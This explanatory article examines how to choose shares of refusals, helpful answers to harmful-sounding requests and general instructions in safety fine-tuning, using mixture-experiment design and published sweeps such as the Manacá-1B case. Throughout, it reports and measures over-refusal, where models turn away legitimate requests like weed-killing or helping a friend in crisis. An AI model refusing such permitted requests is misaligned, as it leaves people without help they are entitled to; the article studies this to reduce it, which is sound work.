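# Using mixture-experiment design to choose safety and helpfulness data proportions in fine-tuning

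## The problem: dividing a fine-tuning dataset between safety and helpfulness

Supervised fine-tuning turns a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant. After pretraining, the first and much longer stage of training, a model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore collect requests, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model until similar answers become probable. The dataset usually mixes several kinds of data. Some examples make the model cautious, some keep that caution from extending to harmless requests, and some keep the model useful for everything else. Developers have to decide how much of each kind to include. Statisticians have studied decisions like this since the 1950s, at first for products such as foods and chemicals, and they call the experiments that inform these decisions mixture experiments.

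### What the dataset contains

The objective of fine-tuning fits on one line. Training teaches the model to imitate the target answers, and it does so, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains, by minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a dataset of $N$ requests $x_i$, each with a target answer $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

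Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole target answer. The model builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. A low probability on a target token means a high loss. Now suppose that the examples come from three kinds of data, in shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The average splits accordingly:

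$$\mathcal{L} = p_1\mathcal{L}_1 + p_2\mathcal{L}_2 + p_3\mathcal{L}_3, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the average loss on the first kind alone, and so on. Each kind of data is a *component*, and the set of shares is a *blend*. The blend sets how hard each component pulls on the model. Unfortunately the equation is no help with what a developer actually wants to know, which is how often the finished model will refuse or comply. Neither rate appears in it.

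One component consists of refusals of harmful requests. In a typical pair from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the request is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and the target answer is an apology, a refusal and an offer to help with something legal.

Another component consists of helpful answers to legitimate requests that sound harmful. For example, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a request about monitoring a public official's upcoming appearances to voice disapproval there. The target answer recommends official websites, newsletters and public meeting agendas, then adds a caution about harassment.

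The remaining component is general instructions, the ordinary tasks people give an assistant. Bianchi and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a public dataset of machine-written instructions and answers.

Datasets differ in which of these three types of data they include. Bianchi and colleagues used refusals and general instructions. Li and colleagues put refusals and helpful answers into their safety dataset, then used it to train a model that had already been trained on Alpaca. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, combined all three in one dataset. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) calls it "crucial" to separate safety data that the model should refuse from safety data that it should answer, so that the developers can balance the two during training.

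### Two ways to fail

*Unsafe compliance* is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and *over-refusal* is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. Either is trivial to eliminate alone. For example, a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, but it is useless.

Less extreme models have the same problem. Suppose a gardener asks, "How can I kill weeds?" If nearly every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, a model that refuses whenever the word appears will fit the training data very well, but it will also refuse the gardener. Adding refusals to the dataset makes the model safer on harmful requests but less helpful on harmless ones that resemble them.

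Bianchi and colleagues measured this on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They kept the general data at 20,000 instructions and added 100 to 2,000 refusals. With no refusals added, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 refusals was enough to cut harmfulness substantially. At 2,000, about 9% of the data, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests with alarming wording.

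Li and colleagues supplied such requests. They trained the same starting model three times, each time on 2,400 examples, changing only which examples they used. They averaged the results over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones.

| Blend of 2,400 examples | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests with safe answers | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half and half | 4.4% | 27.7% |
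| All harmless requests that sound harmful | 27.4% | 18.1% |

They compare the relation between safety and usefulness to a seesaw, which fits the two extremes better than the middle row. If the two kinds of data traded off at a constant rate, an even split would land halfway between the extremes, at 14.7% unsafe compliance and 37.3% over-refusal. The model trained on the even split did about ten points better on both. There is only one result per blend, so some of the gap may be chance variation in training, but ten points seems large for chance alone. If such results are common, the blend is worth choosing carefully, because a good one can give more safety and more usefulness than a constant trade-off would.

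Other fine-tuning studies find the same tension. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data protected the model's other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. In *DataRx* (2026), better safety mostly came with more over-refusal, but with one source of safety data, a larger safety share sometimes made attacks on the model more successful. The suggested explanation is that the model overfitted to examples covering too narrow a range of risks. A developer therefore can't assume that more safety data will make a model safer, or predict the size of the effect.

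### Why a share is unlike other settings

Most training settings can be chosen independently. Li and colleagues, for example, tried all 108 combinations of six learning rates, three numbers of passes through the data and six batch sizes. The shares of each type of data in a blend depend on each other because they must add up to 100%. If half the blend is refusals, helpful answers and general instructions have to fit in the other half.

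If a dataset is fixed at 10,000 examples, raising the share of refusals from 20% to 30% means removing 1,000 other examples. The effect of adding refusals therefore depends on which examples they replace. If they replace helpful answers to harmful-sounding requests, over-refusal will probably rise, both because there are more refusals and because there are fewer counterexamples. If they replace general instructions, the counterexamples remain, but the model's other abilities may get worse.

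Statistical software manuals, such as JMP's *Mixture Designs* (2025), distinguish mixture experiments from other experiments by the constraint that the proportions must sum to 100%. The components need not be physical ingredients. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) cites earlier studies that treated an advertising budget as a mixture, with the channels as components.

Adding other data to a fine-tuning dataset lowers the share of safety examples even if none are removed. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters on a set of adversarial prompts, then repeated the training with the same prompts in the same order, interleaved one for one with harmless prompts worded to look adversarial. With the harmless prompts added, refusal of plain harmless requests fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, depending on how the researchers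 had picked the adversarial prompts. However, attacks from a jailbreak test, which disguises harmful requests to get them past a model's refusals, succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often. The share of safety examples had halved, but the dataset had also doubled in size, so the loss of safety can't be attributed to the change in share alone.

### The triangle of possible blends

With three components, every possible blend can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle. In this example, the top corner represents refusals, the lower left represents helpful answers to harmful-sounding requests, and the lower right represents general instructions. A dataset at a corner contains only that component, one on a side leaves out the component at the opposite corner, and one at the centre contains a third of each. A component's share is the point's distance from the side opposite that component's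 corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height, so a blend halfway up the triangle is 50% refusals.

Statisticians call the set of all possible blends the *simplex*. It is a line segment for two components, this triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Materials engineers also use the simplex. In *i-Tac* (2026), the corners of the triangle represent three printable materials, and the researchers made fifteen samples at chosen points in it to learn how the properties of a soft sensor skin depend on the proportions of each material.

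*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested real blends of fine-tuning data. In each round, an AI agent divided a budget of one million training tokens among safety conversations, harmless borderline requests and general instructions. Training restarted each round from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better, so a high score on borderline requests means little over-refusal.

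| Blend (safety / borderline / general) | Safety | Borderline requests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 35% / 45% / 20% | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |

On the triangle, these three blends lie on a straight line parallel to the left side, because the general share stayed at 20%. The agent moved down that line without testing blends elsewhere in the triangle. The best blend may be on the line, but a developer can't determine that from these results.

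The table does not establish that less safety data makes a safer model, because the agent also changed which examples it drew within each component. When it used the 35/45/20 blend for two more rounds, the safety score was 3.97 and then 4.67. Dou and Yang attribute these differences to the choice of examples, but they trained only one model per selection, so chance in training may also account for part of them. Either way, a blend's proportions predict the model's behaviour only as long as the components stay the same.

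### Runs, responses and what they cost

A *run* consists of training one model on one blend and evaluating it. A *response* is any quantity measured afterwards, such as the over-refusal rate. After enough runs, a developer can fit an equation, called a *response surface*, that predicts a response from the blend. The name comes from plotting the predicted response, such as over-refusal, as a height above each point of the triangle, which produces a surface. Unsafe compliance has its own surface, and the blends that keep it low will generally differ from those that keep over-refusal low. Henry Scheffé introduced the standard equations for mixtures in 1958.

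The fitted equation matters because testing every blend can take too much computation. In steps of 5 percentage points, there are 231 possible blends of three types of data and 1,771 of four, before any repeats to average out chance. Li and colleagues needed 0.99 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) to fine-tune on their 2,400 examples. At that rate, all 231 blends would take about 230 GPU-hours, and a developer with a small dataset might reasonably try them all. The same researchers put one run at 289 GPU-hours for WildJailbreak, a safety dataset of 262,000 examples, when trained together with general data as its creators had done. At that rate, the 231 blends would take about 67,000 GPU-hours. Every run also needs evaluation, in which the new model answers all the test prompts and, usually, another model grades the answers. With large datasets and large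 models, developers can therefore do only a limited number of runs, and a method for choosing blends should be judged by the blend it finds within that limit.

One way to save compute is a *proxy run*, which uses a smaller model or less data to predict the result of the full run. In pretraining there is hardly an alternative, since testing even one blend at full scale means pretraining a full model. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained hundreds of 30-million-parameter models to choose data for a one-billion-parameter model. Proxy runs need to rank the blends correctly, but they don't need to predict the exact results. Mao and Du describe correct ranking as the assumption that transfer from small models to large ones depends on.

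### The question, and the missing experiment

For a given number of runs, does a planned mixture experiment find a better blend than successive guesses?

The direct test is to give two groups the same components, the same base model and, say, twelve runs each. One group would choose each blend by looking at the last result and adjusting. The other would spread its runs over the triangle according to a design, fit response surfaces for unsafe compliance and over-refusal, and pick the blend with the best predicted results. Each group would then train a final model on its chosen blend, and the two models would be compared on prompts that neither group had used. The experiment would have to be repeated often enough to rule out luck.

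No published study appears to apply a classical mixture design to safety and helpfulness data, though a few come close. Dou and Yang searched over the right components, but an agent proposed the blends and the main comparison was with a random mixture. They left comparisons with stronger methods, such as Bayesian optimisation (a search that picks each run from a probabilistic model of the results so far), to future work. Mao and Du used classical mixture designs, but on pretraining data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fitted an equation to small fine-tuning runs and derived the best data weights from it. They optimised for validation loss, the model's prediction error on held-out text, but a model can predict text well and still refuse harmless questions about weeds.

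The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from three kinds of study. *Fine-tuning sweeps*, which include most of the studies above, measure safety and helpfulness after fine-tuning. But they usually vary one quantity at a time, so they cover at most a line through the triangle, and they rarely compare ways of choosing the runs. *Pretraining studies* do compare ways of choosing the runs, sometimes including classical designs. However, they mix text domains such as web pages and source code, mostly measure loss, and can use several hundred proxy runs where a fine-tuning team might have a dozen. *Optimisation benchmarks* compare search methods on problems where testing a candidate takes few resources or the results already exist. They allow the fairest comparison between planning the runs in advance and choosing them step by step. Whether their findings apply to refusal rates depends on how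 closely the benchmark problems resemble the way responses vary across this triangle, which hardly anyone has mapped so far.

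## How developers find a blend by trial and error

Developers usually guess a blend, train a model on it, look at what the model gets wrong and change the data. Some then check whether their final blend is a good one by running a *one-factor sweep*, a series of training runs that varies one quantity in regular steps and holds the others fixed.

Developers often start with a round number. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which studies safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning, uses 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones as its default fine-tuning dataset. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) treats 15% safety data as realistic for production models and compares it with 0% and 100%. The two safety proportions, 50% and 15%, differ by more than a factor of three, so a developer who copies either one still has to find out whether it suits their model and data.

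### Three blends for a Portuguese model

Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, is an unusually well-documented case. Menezes and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 291,223 general examples, after which it refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests. Over two generations of the model, they tried three times to fix this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and failed each time. A second, much smaller round of supervised fine-tuning on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions worked, though they needed three attempts to get the blend right.

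| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General instructions | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Over-refusal (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 (81.7%) | 145 (7.7%) | 200 (10.6%) | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 1,539 (45.5%) | 145 (4.3%) | 1,700 (50.2%) | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 1,539 (43.7%) | 280 (8.0%) | 1,700 (48.3%) | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts. For v3, Menezes and colleagues report a general share of 48.7%, but 1,700 of 3,384 examples is 50.2%. The difference is too small to affect anything below.

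Before v2, the blend contained refusals of only 50 harmful requests, and general instructions made up about 49% of it. To make the model safer, the researchers collected 465 harmful requests and generated 1,539 refusals from them. They left the number of general instructions at 200, so the share of general instructions fell to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%.

For v3, they raised the number of general instructions to 1,700, which restored roughly the old share. The model now refused 8 of the 34 legitimate prompts instead of 17, though it also complied with two of the 16 harmful ones. Some of the remaining refusals were bad. For example, the model could turn away someone who wanted to help a friend in crisis. This may be partly because the extra general data had diluted the helpful answers from 7.7% of the blend to 4.3%.

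For v4, the researchers nearly doubled the helpful answers in the training data, partly by repeating good answers to requests about crises. Over-refusal fell to 4 of 34 prompts. They stopped there and tested v4 on larger sets of prompts, where it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. They read the six responses that the automatic scoring had counted as safety failures and found only one real failure.

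The fall in over-refusal from 17 prompts to 8 is probably real, but the fall from 8 to 4 could easily be luck. The larger tests show that v4 is a good model, but v3 was not run on them, so they can't show that v4 is better than v3.

### A sweep of one share

Menezes and colleagues say they reached v4 by "hypothesis-guided trial and error". They then varied the share of general data more systematically, training six models with shares from 10% to 60% while keeping the same 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers, starting model and training settings.

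Every dataset contains 1,819 refusals and helpful answers combined, so a dataset with a general share of $g$ needs $1{,}819/(1-g)$ examples in total. The table shows how this changed the rest of the blend.

| General share | Total examples | Refusal share | Helpful share | Harmful prompts refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,021 | 76.1% | 13.9% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 20% | 2,274 | 67.7% | 12.3% | 100% | 14.7–32.4% |
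| 30% | 2,599 | 59.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 3,032 | 50.8% | 9.2% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 3,638 | 42.3% | 7.7% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 4,548 | 33.8% | 6.2% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

(The over-refusal rate at 30% follows from a combined score that the researchers give for that blend. At 20%, the rate lay somewhere between its neighbours.)

The researchers recommend 40% general data and call 40–50% the "knee point", beyond which adding more is no longer worthwhile. But the test was small, so one changed answer moves the rate by about 6 percentage points on the 16 harmful prompts and about 3 on the 34 legitimate ones. They also trained each blend only once, so they could not tell the blend's effect from chance variation in training, and they tried only one size of model. They want 150–300 prompts of each kind before they claim that the knee is real.

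Several things also changed at once between runs, so testing on more prompts would not show which one reduced over-refusal. Between the first run and the last, the general share rose from 10% to 60%, the refusal share fell from 76% to 34%, the helpful share fell from 14% to 6%, and the dataset more than doubled. Each model made three passes through its data, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. Over-refusal fell from 11 prompts to 2 between the 10% and 50% general-data blends. The drop could be due to the added general data, the smaller share of refusals, or the longer training.

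The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the result. Suppose a developer can use only 2,000 examples. With a 50% general share and the same ratio of refusals to helpful answers, the set would contain about 846 refusals and 154 helpful answers. The sweep doesn't show whether 846 refusals would make the model as safe as 1,539 did, because every run had 1,539.

The small rise in over-refusal at 60% is ambiguous in the same way. Menezes and colleagues say it may be noise, but they hesitate to dismiss it because it appeared in both groups of legitimate prompts. If it is real, the shrinking share of helpful answers explains it at least as well as an excess of general instructions does.

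v4 offers a rough check on the noise. Its blend was 43.7% refusals, 8.0% helpful answers and 48.3% general instructions. The sweep's 50% blend was 42.3%, 7.7% and 50.0%, which is almost the same. Yet v4 refused 4 of the 34 legitimate prompts and the sweep's model refused 2. The rise between 50% and 60% was also from 2 prompts to 4. A gap that two nearly identical blends can produce is poor evidence for a bend in the curve.

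The combined score (the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of legitimate prompts answered) doesn't establish a knee either. It is 92.1 at 30% general data, 92.5 at 40% and 90.7 at 50%. By the same formula, the 60% blend scores 90.9, slightly more than the 50% blend, although only the 50% blend is in the supposed best range. The sweep does show that 10% general data was too little in this setting, and that the results from 30% to 60% were too similar for these tests to rank.

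The published sweep also covers only two responses, safety and over-refusal, although the model's other abilities changed too. On a Portuguese test of following exact instructions, the model scored 27.8% before the safety round, and v4 scored 22.2%. A developer who cares about such tasks might accept a little more over-refusal to recover some of the lost score, but would need to know how that score changes along the sweep.

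The most useful comparison in the report may be one the researchers did not plan, between v2 and the sweep's 10% blend. Both contained the same refusals and almost the same number of general instructions (200 and 202). They differed mainly in helpful answers, with 145 in v2 and 280 in the 10% blend. The model over-refused 17 prompts with v2 and 11 with the 10% blend. v3 and v4 differed in the same way, with 8 and 4 over-refusals. Either gap could be chance, but in both pairs the blend with more helpful answers had fewer over-refusals. The 10% blend had only 135 more helpful answers than v2, whereas v3 had 1,500 more general instructions than v2 and nine fewer over-refusals.

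The ratio of helpful answers to refusals looks well worth exploring, but the sweep never changed it. On the triangle, all nine blends lie on two lines that meet at the general-instructions corner. Refusals outnumber helpful answers by 10.6 to 1 on the line through v2 and v3, and by 5.5 to 1 on the line through v4 and the sweep. No blend had more than 14% helpful answers. Li and colleagues got good results with an even split between refusals and helpful answers, which is far from both lines.

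### What shape the responses take

Other fine-tuning studies suggest that responses don't change in proportion to the shares, so a few runs at the corners of the triangle may not be enough to predict the results of other blends.

In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, most of the improvement in safety came from the first 500 to 1,000 added refusals, but over-refusal kept rising as more were added. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.2% with no safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples. Results were similar for their larger LLaMA model and a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model.

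The position of these curves doesn't carry over to other projects, however. The model behind them was already badly overcautious at 9% safety data, whereas v4 refused only about a tenth of its legitimate prompts after training on data that was 44% refusals. The models, languages and test prompts all differ, and v4's training data included helpful answers as counterexamples. The 9% and 44% are also shares of different totals. Manacá had already trained on 291,223 other examples, and if those are counted, refusals made up only about 0.5% of its fine-tuning data.

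Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, found diminishing returns from adding safety data at a larger scale. They used DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, so their numbers are only a rough guide here. They mixed safety data with about 260,000 general examples. With Llama 3 8B, 20,000 safety examples raised the share of safe responses to hard real-world requests from 53.8% to 70.9%, and the average score on general benchmarks stayed at 67.3%. Another 40,000 safety examples raised safety by less than 7 points and cut the benchmark average by more than 7.

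They also found that the amount of safety data that is useful depends on its type. Some harmful requests show bad intent without any explicitly dangerous content, and about 3,000 examples of these were enough. Others involve specific harmful facts or terms, and the model kept improving on these with up to 100,000 examples. Tan and colleagues think that the first type teaches the model how to respond, whereas the second requires knowledge that the model may lack. Their recommended set of 14,000 safety examples reached 90.2% safety on the same requests with no loss on the benchmarks. But they trained that model with a modified version of DPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the blend.

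Whether safety data helps at all can depend on its source. *DataRx* covers the case where a developer takes a model that is already fairly safe, fine-tunes it for a task such as school mathematics, and mixes in safety data to stop its safety from eroding. After training on task data alone, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 20.2% of harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks. The researchers then added one safety example for every 100 task examples:

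| Source and choice of safety examples | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% |
| Aegis, longest responses | 53.7% |
| Aegis, chosen by the DataRx method | 4.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by the DataRx method | 13.7% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. The DataRx method uses the model's internal activations to measure how strongly an answer signals refusal, then ranks examples by how much higher the target answer scores than the model's own answer. In a separate test on mathematics, increasing the share of random BeaverTails examples made the model less safe, which the researchers attributed to noisy data.

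All the blends in that table except the one in the first row have the same proportions. Their results range from 4.3% to 59.2% because they contain different examples. A developer who optimised only the share of random BeaverTails data would have missed the effect of choosing different examples.

The choice of general data may also matter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* combined about 4,000 safety examples with each of three general datasets. LIMA, a small set of carefully written answers, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. OpenOrca, a much bigger collection, gave a smaller gain and the smallest loss. But LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, while the researchers used 10,000 from OpenOrca, so safety data made up about 80% of the LIMA blend and 29% of the OpenOrca blend. That difference alone could explain the result, since increasing the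 amount of OpenOrca data also reduced both the safety gain and the loss of general ability. UltraChat, the third dataset, is a fairer comparison with OpenOrca because the researchers used 10,000 examples from each. The model lost more general ability with UltraChat than with OpenOrca.

The same study suggests that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, can avoid part of the problem. When the researchers trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on 4,000 safety and 12,000 general examples, unsafe answers on a jailbreak test fell from 40.1% to 16.3%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 71.2% to 61.4%. With LoRA and no general data, unsafe answers fell to 7.8% and the mathematics score was 70.2%.

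If that holds widely, some developers can drop general instructions from the blend, but they would probably still need the helpful answers. Bianchi et al. and Menezes et al. both used LoRA, and both produced models that refused at least half of their legitimate test prompts when the blend was wrong.

### How larger projects set their blends

Large projects have more computing power, but each run uses more of it and they have more datasets to balance. Their reports describe a combination of judgement, partial tests and gradual adjustment.

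*Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Its developers chose a fine-tuning blend and then removed parts of it one at a time. Removing the safety data changed the average safety score but left most other skills about the same, and they concluded that safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest. This suggests that a team can work on safety without constantly checking its mathematics scores, but the test compared only two amounts of safety data, the chosen one and zero. Tan and colleagues also saw no loss of general ability at first, and then a large loss when they tripled the safety data.

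The Allen Institute for AI, which led that project, later built the Olmo 3 models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Out of 2.1 million examples, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 10,957 came from CoCoNot, a safety dataset. With this many datasets of this size, developers cannot try every combination.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team chose blends for two later stages of training. For preference training, experiments with long reasoning answers took a lot of computing power, so the team first compared blends using answers without reasoning. It then tried the three best blends on the reasoning model and kept the best one. For reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores for its answers, even testing a shortlist was impractical because one run of the 7-billion-parameter model took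 about 15 days with the team's first software. The developers instead trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, noted which test scores improved, and occasionally ran the whole blend to check that it was stable. The final blend had roughly equal amounts of data from each domain, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following. The developers reused it for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and computing power to search again.

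The domains in that stage were mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, so the resulting proportions do not apply to refusals. The method would carry over to safety data, but training on one dataset at a time tests only the corners of the simplex, and those results can be misleading. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, results from the two pure datasets did not indicate how well the even split would do. Occasionally training on the whole blend protects against this.

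When Infosys built Mify-Coder, a programming model with 2.5 billion parameters, its early blends contained a high proportion of harmful prompts. According to *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), these blends made the model better at recognising unsafe requests, but it also refused more harmless ones. The team gradually reduced the harmful share to one harmful example for every four general ones. It also changed the proportion of safety data during training, so a single point on the simplex doesn't fully describe the model's training data.

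The report doesn't give the other ratios the team tried or the refusal rates at each step, so another developer can copy the 1:4 ratio but can't tell whether 1:3 or 1:6 would have been nearly as good. It does give results for three blends of code, text and mathematics from the earlier pretraining stage. The chosen blend was clearly the best on one of four tests and within about a point of the best on the others.

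### The case for trial and error

The Manacá team reached a good blend in three runs, and the six planned runs that followed did not find one that the tests could distinguish from it. This is a reason to doubt that these developers should have planned their experiments better.

One reason is that developers usually start with some knowledge of what works. The team knew that its earlier blend had been about half general instructions and that the model trained on it had refused less, so when v2 failed, they could see what had changed and reverse it. A design that spread its first runs evenly over the triangle would have included blends that an experienced developer could have ruled out, such as one made entirely of refusals.

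Trial and error also lets developers change the components themselves. When v3 refused people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, the team read those failures and added data that addressed them. A mixture experiment on v3's components would have found their best proportions, but that blend could still have been worse than v4 because the helpful component had too few answers to such requests. Being able to change the data is a serious advantage, given how much the choice of examples mattered in *DataRx*.

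Three runs understates the work, though, because it leaves out the earlier generation of the model, which supplied the general share that v3 went back to, and three failed attempts with DPO. The method also gives no indication of when to stop. The team stopped at v4 because the results were good, but they hadn't tried any blend with a substantially larger share of helpful answers. Their sweep didn't test one either, so its failure to improve on v4 is weak evidence about what six more widely spread runs could have found.

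Reading the model's failures is a good way to decide what each component should contain. Once those decisions are stable, a planned experiment can help the developer choose how much of each component to use.

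## Defining the experiment: components, limits, amounts and measurements

A mixture experiment varies the proportions of the components and keeps everything else fixed. This is difficult because a team that finds bad data wants to fix it immediately. Menezes and colleagues improved the Manacá model by changing its set of helpful answers partway through, but they warn that this change prevents a point-by-point comparison between their early versions and the later sweep. Before the first run, a developer therefore has to decide what the components are, how far each share may vary, how much data to use in total and how to measure the results.

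### Which datasets form a component

If a team with a dozen datasets makes each one a component, the number of blends it must test rises quickly. An equation that allows every pair of components to interact has 6 terms for three components, 10 for four and 78 for twelve, and it needs at least as many different blends as it has terms. Mao and Du worked with 17 domains of pretraining text, which gave 153 terms, but they had results from 512 small proxy models. Food scientists, whose budgets seem closer to those of a fine-tuning team, use fewer components. Squeo, De Angelis and colleagues (2021), in *Background, Applications and Issues of the Experimental Designs for Mixture*, reviewed 96 food studies and found that most used three components. In 35 of the studies, ten experiments or fewer were enough.

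Most datasets have to share a component with others. Two datasets belong together if they should push the responses in the same direction and the developer is willing to raise or lower them together. Refusals of fraud requests and refusals of weapons requests probably meet both conditions. Refusals don't belong with helpful answers to harmful-sounding requests, even though both are often labeled "safety data". Grouping them would turn all three blends that Li and colleagues tested into the same point, 100% safety data, despite their very different over-refusal rates.

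Quality can vary within a group too. In *DataRx*, randomly chosen Aegis examples made the model safer, while the same amount of BeaverTails made it less safe. A developer who pooled the two sources would measure only their combined effect and would not see that one of them was harmful. It seems worth first training on each doubtful source separately at the same share, which takes a run or two. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the developer can drop the worse source or make it a separate component.

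The ratio of sources inside each component should stay the same in every run. It can change unnoticed when one source is small. Suppose the helpful component has 800 answers written by people and an unlimited supply written by a model, and the developer uses the human ones first. A blend with 500 helpful answers then contains only human-written ones, while in a blend with 4,000, 80% are model-written. If over-refusal differs between the two blends, the cause could be the share of helpful data or the source of the answers. Keeping a 1:1 ratio avoids this problem but caps the component at 1,600 answers unless the developer repeats some of the human-written ones, which works only up to a point.

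Squeo and colleagues suggest splitting a mixture with many components into smaller parts. For fine-tuning data, that could mean finding a good ratio of refusal sources first, then treating that blend as one component. However, the best ratio within the blend might depend on the rest of the mixture, and this procedure would not detect this.

### Lower limits and the smaller triangle

Textbook designs usually include the corners of the triangle, one of which is a dataset of nothing but refusals. A run there is mostly wasted, because the result is roughly predictable and nobody would release the model. It still gives some information, since the results for pure datasets in the experiment by Li and colleagues revealed that the trade-off was curved. But a developer with twelve runs needs to know about blends that might be good.

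Including extreme blends in the experiment can also make predictions less accurate for practical ones. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so over-refusal may climb steeply and then flatten as the blend approaches pure refusals. A simple equation that also has to fit this curve will fit the practical blends less well. *Getting Your Toe into Mixtures* (Anderson, Whitcomb and Bezener, 2023) recommends restricting the experiment to a desirable region, where a simpler equation is more likely to suffice.

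Suppose a developer requires at least 5% refusals, 5% helpful answers to harmful-sounding requests ("borderline-helpful" data) and 30% general instructions. These minimums use up 40% of the dataset, so the experiment is really about how to divide the other 60%. The possible divisions form a smaller triangle of the same shape as the original. Statisticians describe a point in it with *pseudo-components*, written $z_i$, which are the shares of the part that is still free. The actual share of component $i$ is

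$$x_i = L_i + \Big(1-\sum_j L_j\Big) z_i, \qquad z_1+z_2+z_3=1,$$

where $L_i$ is its lower limit. With the limits above,

$$x_1 = 0.05+0.6z_1,\qquad x_2=0.05+0.6z_2,\qquad x_3=0.30+0.6z_3.$$

The developer can take any standard design, read its points as values of $z$ and convert them into real blends:

| Point in the smaller triangle | $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | Refusals | Borderline-helpful | General |
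|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal corner | 1, 0, 0 | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| Borderline-helpful corner | 0, 1, 0 | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| General corner | 0, 0, 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Middle of a side | ½, ½, 0 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Middle of a side | ½, 0, ½ | 35% | 5% | 60% |
| Middle of a side | 0, ½, ½ | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Centre | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The smaller triangle has 36% of the area of the original. In steps of 5 percentage points it contains 91 blends instead of 231.

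The method is routine in industry. TIBCO's *Designing and Analyzing a Mixture Experiment with Pseudo-Components* uses a bleach that needs at least 30% bromine, 25% powder and 2% hydrochloric acid, which leaves 43% to divide among the three. In a restricted region, the estimated effects of the components tend to be strongly correlated, which makes them hard to separate. According to Minitab's *What is a pseudo-component?*, rescaling usually reduces this problem.

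The reverse conversion is $z_i=(x_i-L_i)/(1-\sum_j L_j)$. Manacá's v4 blend becomes about 0.65, 0.05 and 0.31, which is very close to the edge with the fewest borderline-helpful answers.

These limits are partly guesses, and a bad guess can exclude the best blend. A 30% floor for general data excludes every blend Dou and Yang reported, since theirs had 20%. It also excludes the even split that worked well for Li and colleagues, which contained no general data, though their model had already trained on general instructions. A developer starting from a similar model could reasonably set the floor at zero. If the best predicted blend lies on a limit that came from judgement, it makes sense to move the limit and do a few more runs there.

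### Upper limits and extreme vertices

Upper limits, however, usually cut corners off the triangle. Suppose the developer also caps refusals at 50% and has only enough borderline-helpful answers for 30% of the data. The region is then no longer a triangle, so the standard designs don't fit it.

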